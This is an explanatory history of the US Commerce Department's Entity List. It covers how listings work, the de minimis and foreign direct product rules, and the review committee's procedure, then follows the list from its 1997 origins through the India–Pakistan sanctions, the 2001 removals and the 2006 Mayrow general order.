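# The US Entity List, 1997 to 2026: how a weapons-proliferation list became a general tool of foreign policy

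## What the Entity List is and what a listing does

The Entity List is a public register of foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals to whom nobody may send specified American goods, software or technology without a license from the US Department of Commerce. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps it as a supplement to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of civilian goods and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. According to BIS's *Entity List* guidance, the agency published the first edition in February 1997 to warn exporters about foreign parties whose activities raised the risk that American goods would end up in programs to build weapons of mass destruction. BIS has since widened the grounds for listing to activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy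 interests, which can include human rights abuses and chip smuggling.

The most recent additions date from late November 2026, when BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company that figures in a scandal over Nvidia's chips (Revell 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). BIS listed six other firms in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand at the same time. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), all seven entries carry a license requirement "for all items subject to the EAR" and a "presumption of denial" for license applications. These two terms account for most of what a listing does.

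### Items, uses and users

The Entity List affects a sale only if the item is "subject to the EAR". Under section 734.3 of the regulations, this includes everything physically in the United States, even goods in transit between two foreign countries, and every item of US origin, wherever it is. It also includes foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts or software and, under the foreign direct product rule, some goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Items remain subject to the EAR after they leave the United States. A Malaysian distributor who resells an American chip to a buyer in Thailand is making a "reexport", while one who resells it within Malaysia is making an "in-country transfer". The distributor may need a US license for either.

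Most license requirements depend on the item being exported. BIS maintains the Commerce Control List of sensitive goods, software and technology, and an exporter checks an item's classification against a country chart to see whether it needs a license for a particular destination. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99. Most ordinary merchandise is EAR99, and exporters can send it to most of the world without a license.

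Other license requirements depend on how the item will be used. An ordinary pump needs a license if the seller knows it is going into a nuclear weapons plant. Such a rule is weak because it relies on the seller's knowledge, and buyers for weapons programs don't disclose their purpose. Under the Entity List, the requirement depends on who the user is. The government investigates and publishes the user's name, and every exporter then has the same duty toward that user, whatever the exporter knows about its plans.

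### Reading an entry

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Beijing Fudan Microelectronics Technology, a Chinese chip company, to the list (*Additions and Revisions to the Entity List*, 2025). The entry has five columns. The first gives the country, China, and the second gives the company's full name, two aliases ("Beijing Fudan" and "Beijing Fudan Micro") and a street address in the Dongcheng District of Beijing. The third, the license requirement, reads "For all items subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations) and cites section 744.11, the provision under which BIS made the listing. The fourth, the license review policy, is "Presumption of denial", which means that BIS will normally refuse an application, though the applicant can still argue for approval. The fifth cites the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules.

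Entries vary in all these respects. Names and addresses can run long, because exporters screen customers by name and may miss one that uses an unlisted alias. The Aerospace Information Research Institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has sixteen aliases, and the gene-synthesis and sequencing firm Beijing Tsingke Biotech has more than twenty addresses. In a few cases BIS lists an address with no name, and the license requirement then applies to every entity that uses it. The requirement may cover all items subject to the EAR, only those on the control list, or those on the control list with exceptions. Some entries have a flat "policy of denial" instead of the presumption of denial, while others make exceptions for particular goods. The Aerospace Information Research Institute's entry has an exception for satellite data that the US Geological Survey uses. A numbered footnote on certain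 entries extends the requirement to foreign-made goods under the foreign direct product rule.

The citation column records the history of each entry. The line for Belmicrosystems, a research center in Minsk, has citations from 2010, 2012 and 2025. The list has no column for the reasons behind a listing, so readers can find them only by following the citations. Beijing Fudan's citation, for example, leads to BIS's explanation that it listed the company and six related firms for acquiring American items in support of China's military modernization and for supplying the Chinese military, government and security services directly.

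### One part, three sales

Suppose an American wholesaler sells a $30 cooling fan classified as EAR99. If an electronics firm in Shanghai that is not on the list orders a thousand of them, the wholesaler can ship them without a license, as long as it knows of no forbidden use.

Then Beijing Fudan places the same order. The fan and the country are the same, but the license requirement for this buyer covers all items subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. The wholesaler has to apply for a license and should expect a refusal. According to BIS's *Entity List* questions and answers, the requirement applies whether the listed party is the purchaser, the end user, the final recipient or an intermediary such as a freight forwarder. If the item were also on the control list, the wholesaler would still file one application, and BIS would review it under every applicable policy and deny it if any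 of them required denial.

In the third sale, a Dutch company builds the fan into a laboratory machine and sells the machine to Beijing Fudan for $10,000. Because the machine is foreign-made and outside the United States, it comes under the EAR only if it has enough controlled American content. For most products and destinations, a foreign-made product stays outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up 25 percent or less of its total value, a threshold called the "de minimis" level (section 734.4, as reproduced on the website LegalFix).

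AEB warns in *US export controls* that companies very often overlook the word "controlled." American content counts only if it would need a license to go to the destination country by itself. The buyer's identity doesn't matter for this test, so the $30 fan doesn't count, even though the buyer is on the list. If the machine also contains $2,000 of American electronics that would need a license for China, controlled content is 20 percent, and the Dutch company can sell to Beijing Fudan without a US license. With $2,600 of those electronics, the share is 26 percent, the whole machine becomes subject to the EAR, and the company needs a license that BIS will presumably refuse. At exactly $2,500, the machine is still exempt.

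| Sale to Beijing Fudan | Controlled US content | Subject to the EAR? | License? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 American fan, EAR99 | Not relevant: US origin | Yes | Needed |
| $10,000 Dutch machine, $2,000 of controlled parts | 20 percent | No | Not needed |
| $10,000 Dutch machine, $2,600 of controlled parts | 26 percent | Yes | Needed |

The manufacturer normally values the parts at what it paid for them, since BIS asks for the fair market price in the country of production. A company just over the threshold can therefore get under it by replacing a few American components with foreign ones. The threshold drops to 10 percent for a small group of countries that includes Iran and North Korea. According to BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, it is zero for many military parts going to countries under a US arms embargo and for certain chipmaking equipment. American technology used to design or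 produce the machine does not count as content in it, however valuable the technology was. The foreign direct product rule fills this gap.

### What a listing does not do

A listing does not freeze assets or forbid Americans to buy from the listed party. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* says that a US company can have some dealings with a listed entity, because the license requirements concern only exports, reexports and transfers. It adds that any transaction with such a party carries a "red flag" and that companies should proceed with caution. For example, an American importer may pay a listed factory for finished goods, but if it emails the factory a technical drawing that is subject to the EAR, it has made an export and needs a license.

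The list also does not restrict investment. The think tank CNAS, in *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2023), found at least 74 Chinese companies on the list whose shares Americans could still trade, because the companies were not on the separate Treasury list that restricts trading. A listing does not cover a company's subsidiaries, which need their own entries. A September 2025 rule would have extended listings to firms at least half owned by listed parties, but BIS has suspended it until January 10, 2027. American citizens and companies cannot be listed under section 744.11.

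### How the committee decides

The End-User Review Committee makes listing decisions. The Department of Commerce chairs it, and the other members are the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The present listing criteria, in *§ 744.11* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, date from a 2008 rule. To list a party, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party's past or present conduct goes against US national security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk of such conduct in the future.

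That standard falls well short of proof, and its last part does not require any past conduct. For example, BIS based the Megaspeed rule on a "significant risk" that the seven firms would be involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny notes that BIS did not say any diversion had taken place.

Section 744.11 has five examples of conduct that can justify a listing:

- supporting terrorists;
- strengthening the military of a government that the State Department has designated a sponsor of terrorism;
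- making, moving or servicing conventional weapons in ways that harm US interests;
- obstructing an end-use check, in which US officials visit a buyer to see where the goods went;
- behaving in a way that creates a risk of export violations.

These examples are not exhaustive. The committee can list a firm for conduct that involves no American goods, or for a risk that is not the firm's fault. If a host government keeps US inspectors away for long enough, for example, the committee may list a company because nobody can check on it.

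Any member agency can propose a name. Under the procedure in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee votes within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. Adding an entry takes a majority, while removing or changing one takes a unanimous vote, so three agencies can list a company and any one can block its removal. An agency that loses a vote may appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the President. A veto over a removal can therefore be overturned in principle, but only if another agency appeals. The listed company cannot take part in these appeals.

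The company gets no warning either. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS amend the list without the advance notice and public comment period that federal agencies must usually provide. The September 2025 additions took effect on September 12, four days before they appeared in the Federal Register, although BIS let goods already in transit that day continue if they arrived by October 14. BIS can also notify an individual exporter, without publishing anything, that sales to a named party now need a license, and other sellers of the same goods may not know.

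A listed party that wants to come off must write to the committee's chair and give its reasons. The member agencies vote on the request under the same deadline and unanimity rule, and a Commerce official sends the answer. BIS may remove an entity that has stopped the conduct that got it listed and is unlikely to resume it. A refusal is final and cannot be appealed within the department. BIS estimates that a request takes 15 hours to prepare, which seems low for a company that has to rebut evidence it may never have seen. The committee also reviews the whole list once a year.

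### Other lists

News reports often call the Entity List a "blacklist" and mix it up with four others.

| List | Kept by | Who is on it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | BIS | Foreign parties that the committee judges a risk to US security or foreign policy | License needed for the items in the entry |
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List | Treasury | Targets of US financial sanctions | Assets frozen; US persons may not deal with them or with firms they own by half or more |
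| Denied Persons List | BIS | People and firms, American ones included, that have lost their export privileges, usually after a violation | Nobody may send them items subject to the EAR |
| Military End-User List | BIS | Firms that the US government has found to serve foreign militaries | License needed for a specified set of items |
| Unverified List | BIS | Foreign parties whose good faith BIS could not confirm | No license exceptions; the buyer must sign a statement before license-free shipments |

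The SDN List is the harshest of these for most companies, because so much of world trade passes through dollars and New York banks. CNAS compares being put on it to being ejected from the basic plumbing of the global economy. The Military End-User List covers fewer items and countries than the Entity List. When BIS created it in December 2020, the underlying license requirement applied to China, Russia and Venezuela. A company can be on several lists, and since a March 2024 rule BIS has required export licenses for some parties on the SDN List.

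### Why the totals differ

Published totals for the Entity List rarely agree, usually because people count different things. The regulations use "person" to mean one listed party, whether a human being or a company. An entry is one line on the list, and a party with addresses in two countries has two entries.

BIS's September 2025 rule added 32 entries to the Entity List, which the agency announced as 32 entities. The entries cover 29 companies and institutes, because Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics (HK) is listed three times, under China, Singapore and Taiwan, and Smart Mail Services twice, under Iran and the United Arab Emirates. Seven of the 29 are Fudan firms that BIS listed together for the same reasons, and four others share the name NetForward, so counting each group once gives 20. The rule also corrected typographical errors in 27 older entries, which are easy to mistake for new ones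 in the printed table.

In March 2023, CNAS counted 603 Chinese persons on the Entity List, including subsidiaries, and 398 on the SDN List. The SDN List does not need a separate entry for a subsidiary if a listed parent owns at least half of it, so the two counts cannot show which list covers more Chinese companies.

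## 1997 to 2000: a public list of nuclear and missile programs

Before 1997, American exporters needed a license for any item, however ordinary, if they knew or had reason to know that it was going to a program for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for missiles. But the government seldom told them which foreign buyers ran such programs, and many exporters could not work out how to comply. The Entity List began as an answer to their complaints. By the summer of 1998, the Clinton administration was also using it to punish foreign companies for their conduct, and by that November to punish India and Pakistan for testing nuclear weapons.

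### The catch-all control

The duty grew out of an incident during the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s, when an American company almost shipped Iraq a sophisticated furnace that could have helped to build weapons, according to Odessey (1997), in *Commerce Department Names Names of Weapons Proliferators*, a report for the US Information Agency. American regulations did not control the furnace, but the Commerce Department managed to stop the shipment. President George H. W. Bush's administration responded with the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which it began in 1990 and put into force in 1991.

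Officials call this kind of rule a "catch-all" control because it applies to goods that are on no control list. The United States had used one against nuclear weapons programs since the early 1980s, and the new initiative extended the idea to chemical and biological weapons and missiles. *"Catch All" Controls* (Nilsson 2000), a speech by a Commerce Department export policy analyst, gave two reasons for the initiative. Iraq had used low-level civilian goods to help make chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the government was lifting many of its other controls as the Cold War ended. The department processed 175,000 individual licenses in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. More than 95 percent of American exports were EAR99 items, so a catch-all was almost the only check on whether they reached a weapons program.

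An exporter could come under the rule in two ways. Under the "know" standard, it needed a license if it knew or had reason to believe that the buyer would use the item for weapons. The department published warning signs, and Nilsson's example was a small bakery ordering a high-performance computer. Under the "is informed" process, the government told the exporter that a sale carried an unacceptable risk, either by letter, usually in reply to a question, or by publishing the buyer's name in the Federal Register. Until 1997 it relied on letters, each of which reached only one company. If one pump maker asked about a laboratory in India and learned that it needed a license, a competitor that had not asked and suspected nothing could still ship the same pump there.

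The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), a study for Congress, recorded exporters' complaint that the catch-all rule obliged virtually all of them to set up costly programs for investigating their customers, and so to do the government's intelligence work. Only Germany and Japan had a similar test that applied to all goods. The study's options included repealing the rule, limiting it to cases in which the government had informed the exporter, and giving exporters more information about suspect buyers. Disclosing that information could expose intelligence sources or spoil an investigation, and a published suspicion might be wrong.

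### Six years of argument

The same dangers divided the Clinton administration. Eileen Albanese, who directed the Commerce Department's Office of Exporter Services, told Odessey that the intelligence agencies worried about their sources and methods, while the State Department worried about offending foreign governments. Meanwhile, exporters who asked about a particular customer could not get a timely answer. President Clinton added to the pressure in late 1995, when he relaxed the controls on some high-performance computers and left exporters to screen the buyers. The White House promised to help them, and officials began compiling a list of foreign military and nuclear sites to which sales would still need federal approval, according to the New York Times report *U.S. Adds 6 Chinese Sites to List That Alerts Computer Sellers* (Gerth, 1999).

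In December 1996 the National Security Council settled the dispute with a set of deadlines. When an exporter asked Commerce whether it needed a license for a particular buyer, Commerce would spend two or three weeks collecting information and then send it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The five agencies then had 14 days to decide by simple majority whether to publish the buyer's name. An agency that lost the vote could appeal to more senior officials.

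The voting rule mattered more than the deadlines because, if the guidelines had required consensus, the State Department alone could have kept any name off the list. The 1996 procedure, unlike today's, began with an exporter's question, so the early list depended partly on where American companies hoped to sell.

### One university and one kind of computer

The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security in April 2002, published the first Entity List on February 3, 1997. It consisted of a single line: "Ben Gurion University, Israel for computers between 2,000 and 7,000 Mtops". Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second, was the unit regulators then used to measure a computer's speed.

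BXA based the list on existing regulations, which barred unlicensed exports to certain users and uses and allowed the bureau to inform exporters of a license requirement one at a time or by amending the regulations. It used the list to inform all exporters at once. BXA issued the rule without advance notice or a comment period, saying that it concerned military and foreign affairs, and gave no reason for choosing the university.

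The license requirement was narrow. An American supplier could still send Ben-Gurion University a microscope, a pump or a slower computer on the same terms as any other Israeli customer. The 2,000 to 7,000 band was probably the range in which exporters had just taken over screening from the government, while faster computers already needed a license. If so, the government used the first entry only to tell computer companies that it had already screened this buyer and was not satisfied.

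The suspicion concerned Israel's nuclear research center at Dimona, in the same desert region as the university. Albanese said only that Ben-Gurion University might be involved in activities that could contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Times Higher Education's *Accusation of nuclear arms link hits Israel* (1997) reported that the university had the only nuclear engineering department in Israel, and that a supercomputer from the American maker Cray had arrived there in late 1995 after long negotiations. The article said that intelligence that the university and Dimona were using the machine for joint research "seems to have prompted" the American decision. BXA published no evidence for this, so outsiders could not check it.

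The university's president, Avishai Braverman, protested to the American ambassador. He denied that the university did any research that might lead to weapons, and said that if the objection was to its closeness to Dimona, it was "hogwash". His vice president added that the university's supercomputer work was open to the public. They were angry partly at being singled out. The United States had previously barred two other leading Israeli institutions, the Weizmann Institute of Science and the Technion, from buying supercomputers, but had since relaxed its view of them. A former policy adviser to the Israeli government told Times Higher Education that Washington wanted to be seen delaying Israel's nuclear work because it could not stop Iran and Iraq.

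The listing seems to have hurt the university's reputation more than its narrow terms would suggest. Times Higher Education described the list as a register of institutions that had illegally resold American weapons or misused American technology, which was wrong, since an institution could be listed without any violation. A university spokesperson said the listing had made it hard to get high-tech components and other equipment, although the entry covered only computers. Some suppliers may have preferred to avoid a listed customer altogether. The entry lasted almost 24 years. BXA revised its license requirement in March 2000, according to a later notice in the Federal Register (2001), and Israel National News reported that the first Trump administration lifted the restrictions in its final days at the Israeli government's request.

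### From two entries to eleven

On May 16, 1997, BXA added a second name, Bharat Electronics, an Indian state-owned maker of defense electronics. This time the license requirement covered all items subject to the EAR and all of the company's sites. Under the new voting procedure, a majority of the agencies chose to publish the name, the dissenters appealed, and senior officials upheld the majority's decision.

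The entry was so broad that American companies needed a license to sell Bharat Electronics even food, clothing, household goods or consumer electronics. In September an interagency committee reviewed the resulting license applications, the company's commercial business and new intelligence. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Bharat Electronics Ltd. Federal Register Notice* (1997), the requirement was damaging legitimate trade "without providing any nonproliferation benefit". On October 1, within five months of listing the company, the bureau limited the requirement to its sites in Bangalore and Hyderabad, and to items other than EAR99.

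In the meantime the list had acquired its best-known names. On June 30, 1997, BXA published two rules that added nine entries, all of them for every item subject to the EAR. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1997) contained the nuclear weapons laboratories:

- in Russia, the institutes known as Chelyabinsk-70 and Arzamas-16, with anything else connected to the atomic energy ministry in their two cities;
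- in China, the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, with fifteen named institutes and facilities;
- in India, the Bhabha and Indira Gandhi atomic research centers;
- in Pakistan, the Khan Research Laboratory and the Pakistan Institute for Nuclear Science and Technology;
- in Israel, the Dimona center itself.

The second rule added Indian Rare Earths and Pakistan's National Development Centre.

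The list was meant to prevent cases like that of Chelyabinsk-70, a laboratory that had boasted earlier in 1997 of importing an American supercomputer. *Sites in 5 Countries Identified with Weapons Proliferation* (Odessey, 1997) reports that the boast set off a criminal investigation in the United States and attempts in Congress to reverse Clinton's relaxation of computer controls. After June 30, a computer company that checked the Federal Register could no longer claim it did not know about that customer.

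Dimona was the most awkward name for an American ally, because Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. The Bureau of Export Administration's *BXA Facts Entities* (1997) reproduced a statement by Commerce Under Secretary William Reinsch that officials had found the June additions "involved in developing weapons of mass destruction". By October the bureau was using milder wording, saying that the listed parties presented an "unacceptable risk of diversion" to weapons work. This was a judgment about where goods might end up, without a direct accusation against anyone. The bureau did not explain the change.

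On October 1, 1997, the Bureau of Export Administration's *The Entity List* (1997) had eleven entries: four for India, three for Pakistan, two for Israel and one each for China and Russia. These counts understate the list's reach, because the one Chinese entry covered more institutions than all four Indian entries. BXA warned exporters that the list was not comprehensive. They still had to investigate buyers who were not on it, so publication removed only part of the burden they had complained about. Albanese expected many more names. She also said that a company that changed its ways could come off the list, and that the administration hoped the threat of bad publicity would persuade some to do so.

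### The list as a sanction

The 1997 entries were based on what buyers might do with American goods, but in July 1998 the administration used the list against companies for their suspected sales to others. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Institutions Suspected by the Russian Government of Violating Export Control Legislation*, the Russian government was investigating nine organizations for possible violations of its export laws, and Western news reports had repeatedly accused several of them of helping Iran's ballistic missile program. President Clinton announced sanctions on seven of the nine on July 28.

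The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) put the seven on the Entity List the next day. They included the space company Glavkosmos and the Baltic State Technical University in St. Petersburg. BXA's *Additions to Entity List* (1998) required a license for all items subject to the EAR and set a presumption of denial. It also created a separate section of the regulations for these organizations and described them there as under Russian investigation. BXA deleted that description when it added three more Russian organizations in March 1999 (Federal Register, 1999). The section then applied to "certain entities in Russia" and gave no ground for listing them.

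The United States used the list much more widely after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The Arms Export Control Act required the president to impose sanctions on any country outside the recognized nuclear powers that set off a nuclear device. From June, the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) refused licenses, with a few exceptions, for exports to anyone in either country of goods controlled for nuclear or missile reasons. The law did not require additions to the Entity List, but the administration chose to make them. BXA's *India and Pakistan Sanctions and Other Measures* (1998), which took effect on November 19, presented the listings as a way to "supplement the sanctions".

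The Department of Commerce announced 40 Indian and 46 Pakistani organizations, plus their subordinate bodies. Congress later put the total at nearly 300. A year before the announcement, the list had held eleven entries. BXA divided the organizations into three classes.

| Class | Indian example | License needed for | Review of applications from November 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government nuclear and missile bodies | Indian Space Research Organization | All items subject to the EAR | Denial for nuclear and missile items; presumption of denial for the rest |
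| State-affiliated and private companies | Two divisions of Godrej & Boyce, a manufacturer | All items subject to the EAR | The same, but with a presumption of approval for unrelated sales under existing business arrangements |
| Military bodies | Ishapore Rifle Factory | Items on the control list | Denial for nuclear and missile items; presumption of denial for the rest |

In all three classes, BXA made exceptions for parts that kept civil aircraft safe, and it reviewed applications to export computers under a presumption of denial instead of refusing them outright. The exception for existing business protected American firms more than Indian ones. An exporter that could document a contract or a long record of supplying the same item could expect approval if the sale had nothing to do with nuclear or missile work, while a competitor without such a record could not. The rule set out these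 terms in a new section 744.11. In 2008, BXA's successor reused that number for a different provision, which governs most listings today.

The administration said it wanted to deter weapons work while sparing the people of India and Pakistan, but many of the listed organizations fit that aim poorly. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 744* (1998) included the Defence Food Research Laboratory in Mysore, the Defence Institute of Psychological Research in Delhi, a fire research institute and an institute of mathematics, and required a license to send any of them any American item. It also listed military factories that made clothing and parachutes, and aerospace departments at two of the Indian Institutes of Technology, India's leading engineering schools. These bodies belonged to ministries or agencies that ran weapons programs, which in many cases seems to have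 been the main reason for listing them.

There were also signs of haste. The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) had filed a Pakistani uranium enrichment plant as a military facility and attributed an Indian uranium plant to a fertilizer company, although Roger Majak, the assistant secretary for export administration, said that officials had made a "thorough assessment" before naming anyone. BXA's *Dual-use Export Control Sanctions* (1998) acknowledged that the bureau first posted the names on its website in two files, then had to sort them into three because the division confused people. Majak also promised that publication would ease exporters' burden, while BXA predicted in the rule that exporters would have to file more applications. Both could be true, because a company now knew which Indian buyers were a problem but needed permission to sell them even EAR99 items such as screws.

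### Six Chinese sites

The United States treated China much more gently. On May 28, 1999, the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), now the Bureau of Industry and Security, added six Chinese organizations to the list. Five worked on missiles or spaceflight, including the Shanghai Academy of Spaceflight Technology and the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center. Exporters needed a license to send these five any items other than EAR99. They needed a license to send anything to the sixth, the Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology in Xi'an. BXA would review applications case by case to determine whether a sale would make a "material contribution" to the spread of missiles.

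License applications for exports to the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, received case-by-case review, while those for an aerospace department at an Indian engineering school faced a presumption of denial. The terms differed because the law under which Clinton sanctioned India and Pakistan did not apply to recognized nuclear powers such as China. The terms of an entry were therefore a poor measure of the danger an organization posed.

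The six additions came out in the same week as a report by a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox, which accused the Commerce Department of lax policing of technology exports to China. Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a watchdog group, told Gerth that all six sites had long been known for nuclear or missile work and should have been listed earlier. Majak replied that BXA had added most of them after American companies had asked, months earlier, about possible sales. He blamed the delay on caution about labeling foreign sites and on the need for other agencies' consent. The 1996 procedure was supposed to take about five weeks unless somebody appealed.

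Delay mattered because exporters were doing the screening. American companies sold almost 150 advanced computers to commercial buyers in China in 1996 and 1997, and hundreds more after Congress tightened the rules. Cox told the Senate that China had used American computers for nuclear weapons work, while Majak said there was no evidence of it. Neither claim was easy to prove. Under a confidential 1998 agreement, Chinese officials would check on American goods themselves, "if personnel and resources permit", and invite American embassy staff when they thought it necessary.

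The computer industry objected to any tighter controls. Dan Hoydysh, director of trade policy at the computer maker Unisys, called the Cox committee's advice on which machines to restrict "really outdated". He said that inspecting advanced computers in China more closely was not feasible when worldwide sales would soon reach hundreds of thousands. His argument favored a list of named buyers over limits on computer speed, but such a list could control exports only if it named buyers before the sales took place.

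### The removals of March 2000

In the defense spending act for fiscal year 2000, Congress declared that applying export controls to nearly 300 Indian and Pakistani organizations did not serve American security interests. It wanted controls only on organizations that made "direct and material contributions" to weapons and missile programs, and only on goods that could contribute to those programs. The declaration was not binding, but the administration adopted its language almost word for word.

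The Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Administration Regulations Entity List* (2000) removed 51 Indian entities on March 17, 2000, and dropped two cities from the entry for Bharat Heavy Electricals. Most of the 51 were military factories and defense laboratories, including the food, psychology and fire research institutes and the clothing and parachute plants. Several were centers of basic science, such as the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research and the Saha Institute of Nuclear Physics. BXA removed none of the four Indian organizations it had listed in 1997 and no Pakistani entities. It gave no reason for keeping the Pakistani entities on the list.

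Albanese had suggested in 1997 that organizations might get off the list by changing their conduct. Officials removed the 51 without requiring such changes, because they had decided to concentrate on bodies that contributed directly to weapons. Most of the 51 would not have been listed under that standard.

BXA also relaxed the terms for the government bodies and companies that remained on the list. Exporters still had to apply to send them EAR99 items, but applications now had a presumption of approval instead of denial. The bureau expected more applications as a result, presumably because companies that had given up on these customers would think it worth trying again. The policy of denying all nuclear and missile items to both countries stayed in force until President George W. Bush waived the sanctions in September 2001.

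## 2001 to 2008: from weapons programs to support for terrorism

The September 11 attacks at first led the United States to shorten the Entity List. On September 22, 2001, President George W. Bush waived the remaining sanctions on India and Pakistan, and on October 1 the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) removed most of the organizations it had listed after the two countries' nuclear tests. Officials had no ground for listing a trader who supplied parts for roadside bombs until August 2008. That month the bureau, by then renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), created the present section 744.11 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), largely to deal with such traders, though its wording covered far more.

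### The waiver and the October removals

The administration had wanted to lift the sanctions on India before September 11. Rennack's *India and Pakistan* (2002), a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes official hints and a series of high-level visits during the first eight months of 2001. Pakistan was the harder case, because General Pervez Musharraf had overthrown its elected government in 1999 and the country was behind on its debts to the United States. After the attacks, American officials urgently needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban in Afghanistan, and they felt they had to treat India equally. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, the attacks sped up the decision on Pakistan, which allowed the administration to announce India's relief as well. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the waiver showed that "we will stand by our friends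 who stand by us" (International Information Programs, *Bush Lifts Sanctions Against India, Pakistan*, 2001).

The waiver did not affect the Indian and Pakistani organizations on the Entity List, according to the State Department's *Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (2001), a fact sheet dated September 28. The sanctions law covered aid, loans, arms sales and licenses for certain goods, while BXA had listed the organizations as an extra measure in November 1998. Officials were still reviewing the list when the fact sheet came out, and BXA published the result on October 1.

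*India and Pakistan* (2001), from the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), describes the removals only as "a large number" of entities. By the US government's count, the number of listed Indian organizations fell from 159 to 16. *Out of the blacklist*, in the Indian magazine Frontline, reports that all Indian academic institutions and almost every Indian company were removed. The four remaining Indian entries covered the missile maker Bharat Dynamics, four defense laboratories, the atomic energy establishments, and the headquarters of the space agency with seven of its centers. The figure of 16 excludes the country's nuclear reactors, enrichment plants and heavy water plants, which BXA kept on the list as a class rather than by name.

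Pakistan still had 20 entries on the list. Some were obvious candidates, such as the Khan Research Laboratories and the atomic energy commission. Others were small firms, such as Allied Trading, Orient Importers and Exporters, and the Tempest Trading Company. BXA did not explain what these firms had done, but they had presumably bought goods for the weapons laboratories. Trading companies like these, which make nothing and can easily change their names, became the list's main targets a few years later.

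BXA kept the presumption of approval for EAR99 goods going to the organizations that remained on the Entity List, and it reviewed applications for goods on the control list case by case. American companies therefore still had to apply for licenses to send ordinary goods to these organizations. In fiscal year 2003, about a third of all license applications for India were for EAR99 items, and the government approved about 83 percent of those.

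It is hard to tell how much trade the removals freed. The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) denied 225 license applications in fiscal year 2001, down from 398 the year before. The *BXA 2001 Annual Report* credits the fall largely to the removal of Indian and Pakistani organizations during that year, but the October rule took effect the day after the fiscal year ended on September 30. A likelier cause is the removal of 51 Indian organizations in March 2000 and the softer terms that came with it, since fiscal 2001 was the first full year under those terms. India's finance minister, Yashwant Sinha, said that, except for certain defense supplies, the sanctions "had no meaning" for the Indian economy.

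### Removal as a reward

The organizations removed from the list in October 2001 did not have to show that they had changed their conduct. The rule rested on the President's finding that refusing export licenses to India and Pakistan did not serve American security. The United States later removed other Indian organizations on the same reasoning, but asked India for something in return.

In September 2004, BIS removed the headquarters of the Indian Space Research Organization from the Entity List and stopped requiring licenses for EAR99 goods going to the organization's seven listed centers. It also promised favorable treatment for many goods destined for the non-nuclear parts of Indian nuclear power plants. The Federal Register (2004) presents these as first steps in "transforming the relationship" between the two countries. BIS removed six more Indian entities in August 2005, which the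 Bureau of Industry and Security (2005) described as part of a series of reciprocal steps. India's part included helping American officials verify who was using American goods.

Three Indian nuclear bodies left on the list after the cuts of 2001 stayed there until the Bureau of Industry and Security removed them in January 2025. At the time, Under Secretary Alan Estevez called the list "a powerful tool that can be used to shape behavior". In India's case, it mostly shaped the government's behavior, while the listed laboratories went on with much the same work.

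Russia accounted for fewer of the removals. Bush (2002) told Congress in *Periodic Report on the National Emergency* that the bureau had taken two Russian entities off the list on December 21, 2001. The State Department had decided in November 2000 that lifting the measures against them was in the American interest. Their removal came 13 months after that decision, compared with nine days after the waiver for the Indian and Pakistani entities.

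### Why Mayrow needed its own order

For almost five years after the attacks, American export officials worked against terrorism by other means. BXA lent agents to the FBI, including specialists who searched seized computers for evidence. In December 2001, the United States persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, to adopt the aim of keeping those goods from terrorists. The export regulations also began to require a license for exports to some of the people and groups on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDN).

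These measures did not cover a trading company that bought cheap electronics for someone else and that the Treasury had not designated. On June 5, 2006, BIS issued General Order No. 3 against one such company, Mayrow General Trading of Dubai, and related parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) later explained that the government had information about these parties acquiring, or trying to acquire, electronic components that could go into improvised explosive devices, the homemade bombs, often planted beside roads, that killed American and allied troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. The order required a license to send any item subject to the EAR in a transaction involving Mayrow or the named related parties.

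This had the effect of an Entity List entry, but BIS could not make it one. In 2006 the main grounds for listing were the risk that goods would reach nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programs, and a roadside bomb is a conventional weapon. Section 744.20 also let BIS list parties that the State Department had already sanctioned under certain laws, but BIS had used it only once. BIS had other tools, but it thought an order denying a company's export privileges could be "too rigid or unwarranted", and putting a name on the Unverified List did not create a license requirement, so officials would not see a sale before it happened.

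A general order had no such limits, because BIS wrote each one from scratch and put it in a different part of the regulations. But an exporter that checked its customers against only the Entity List would miss Mayrow.

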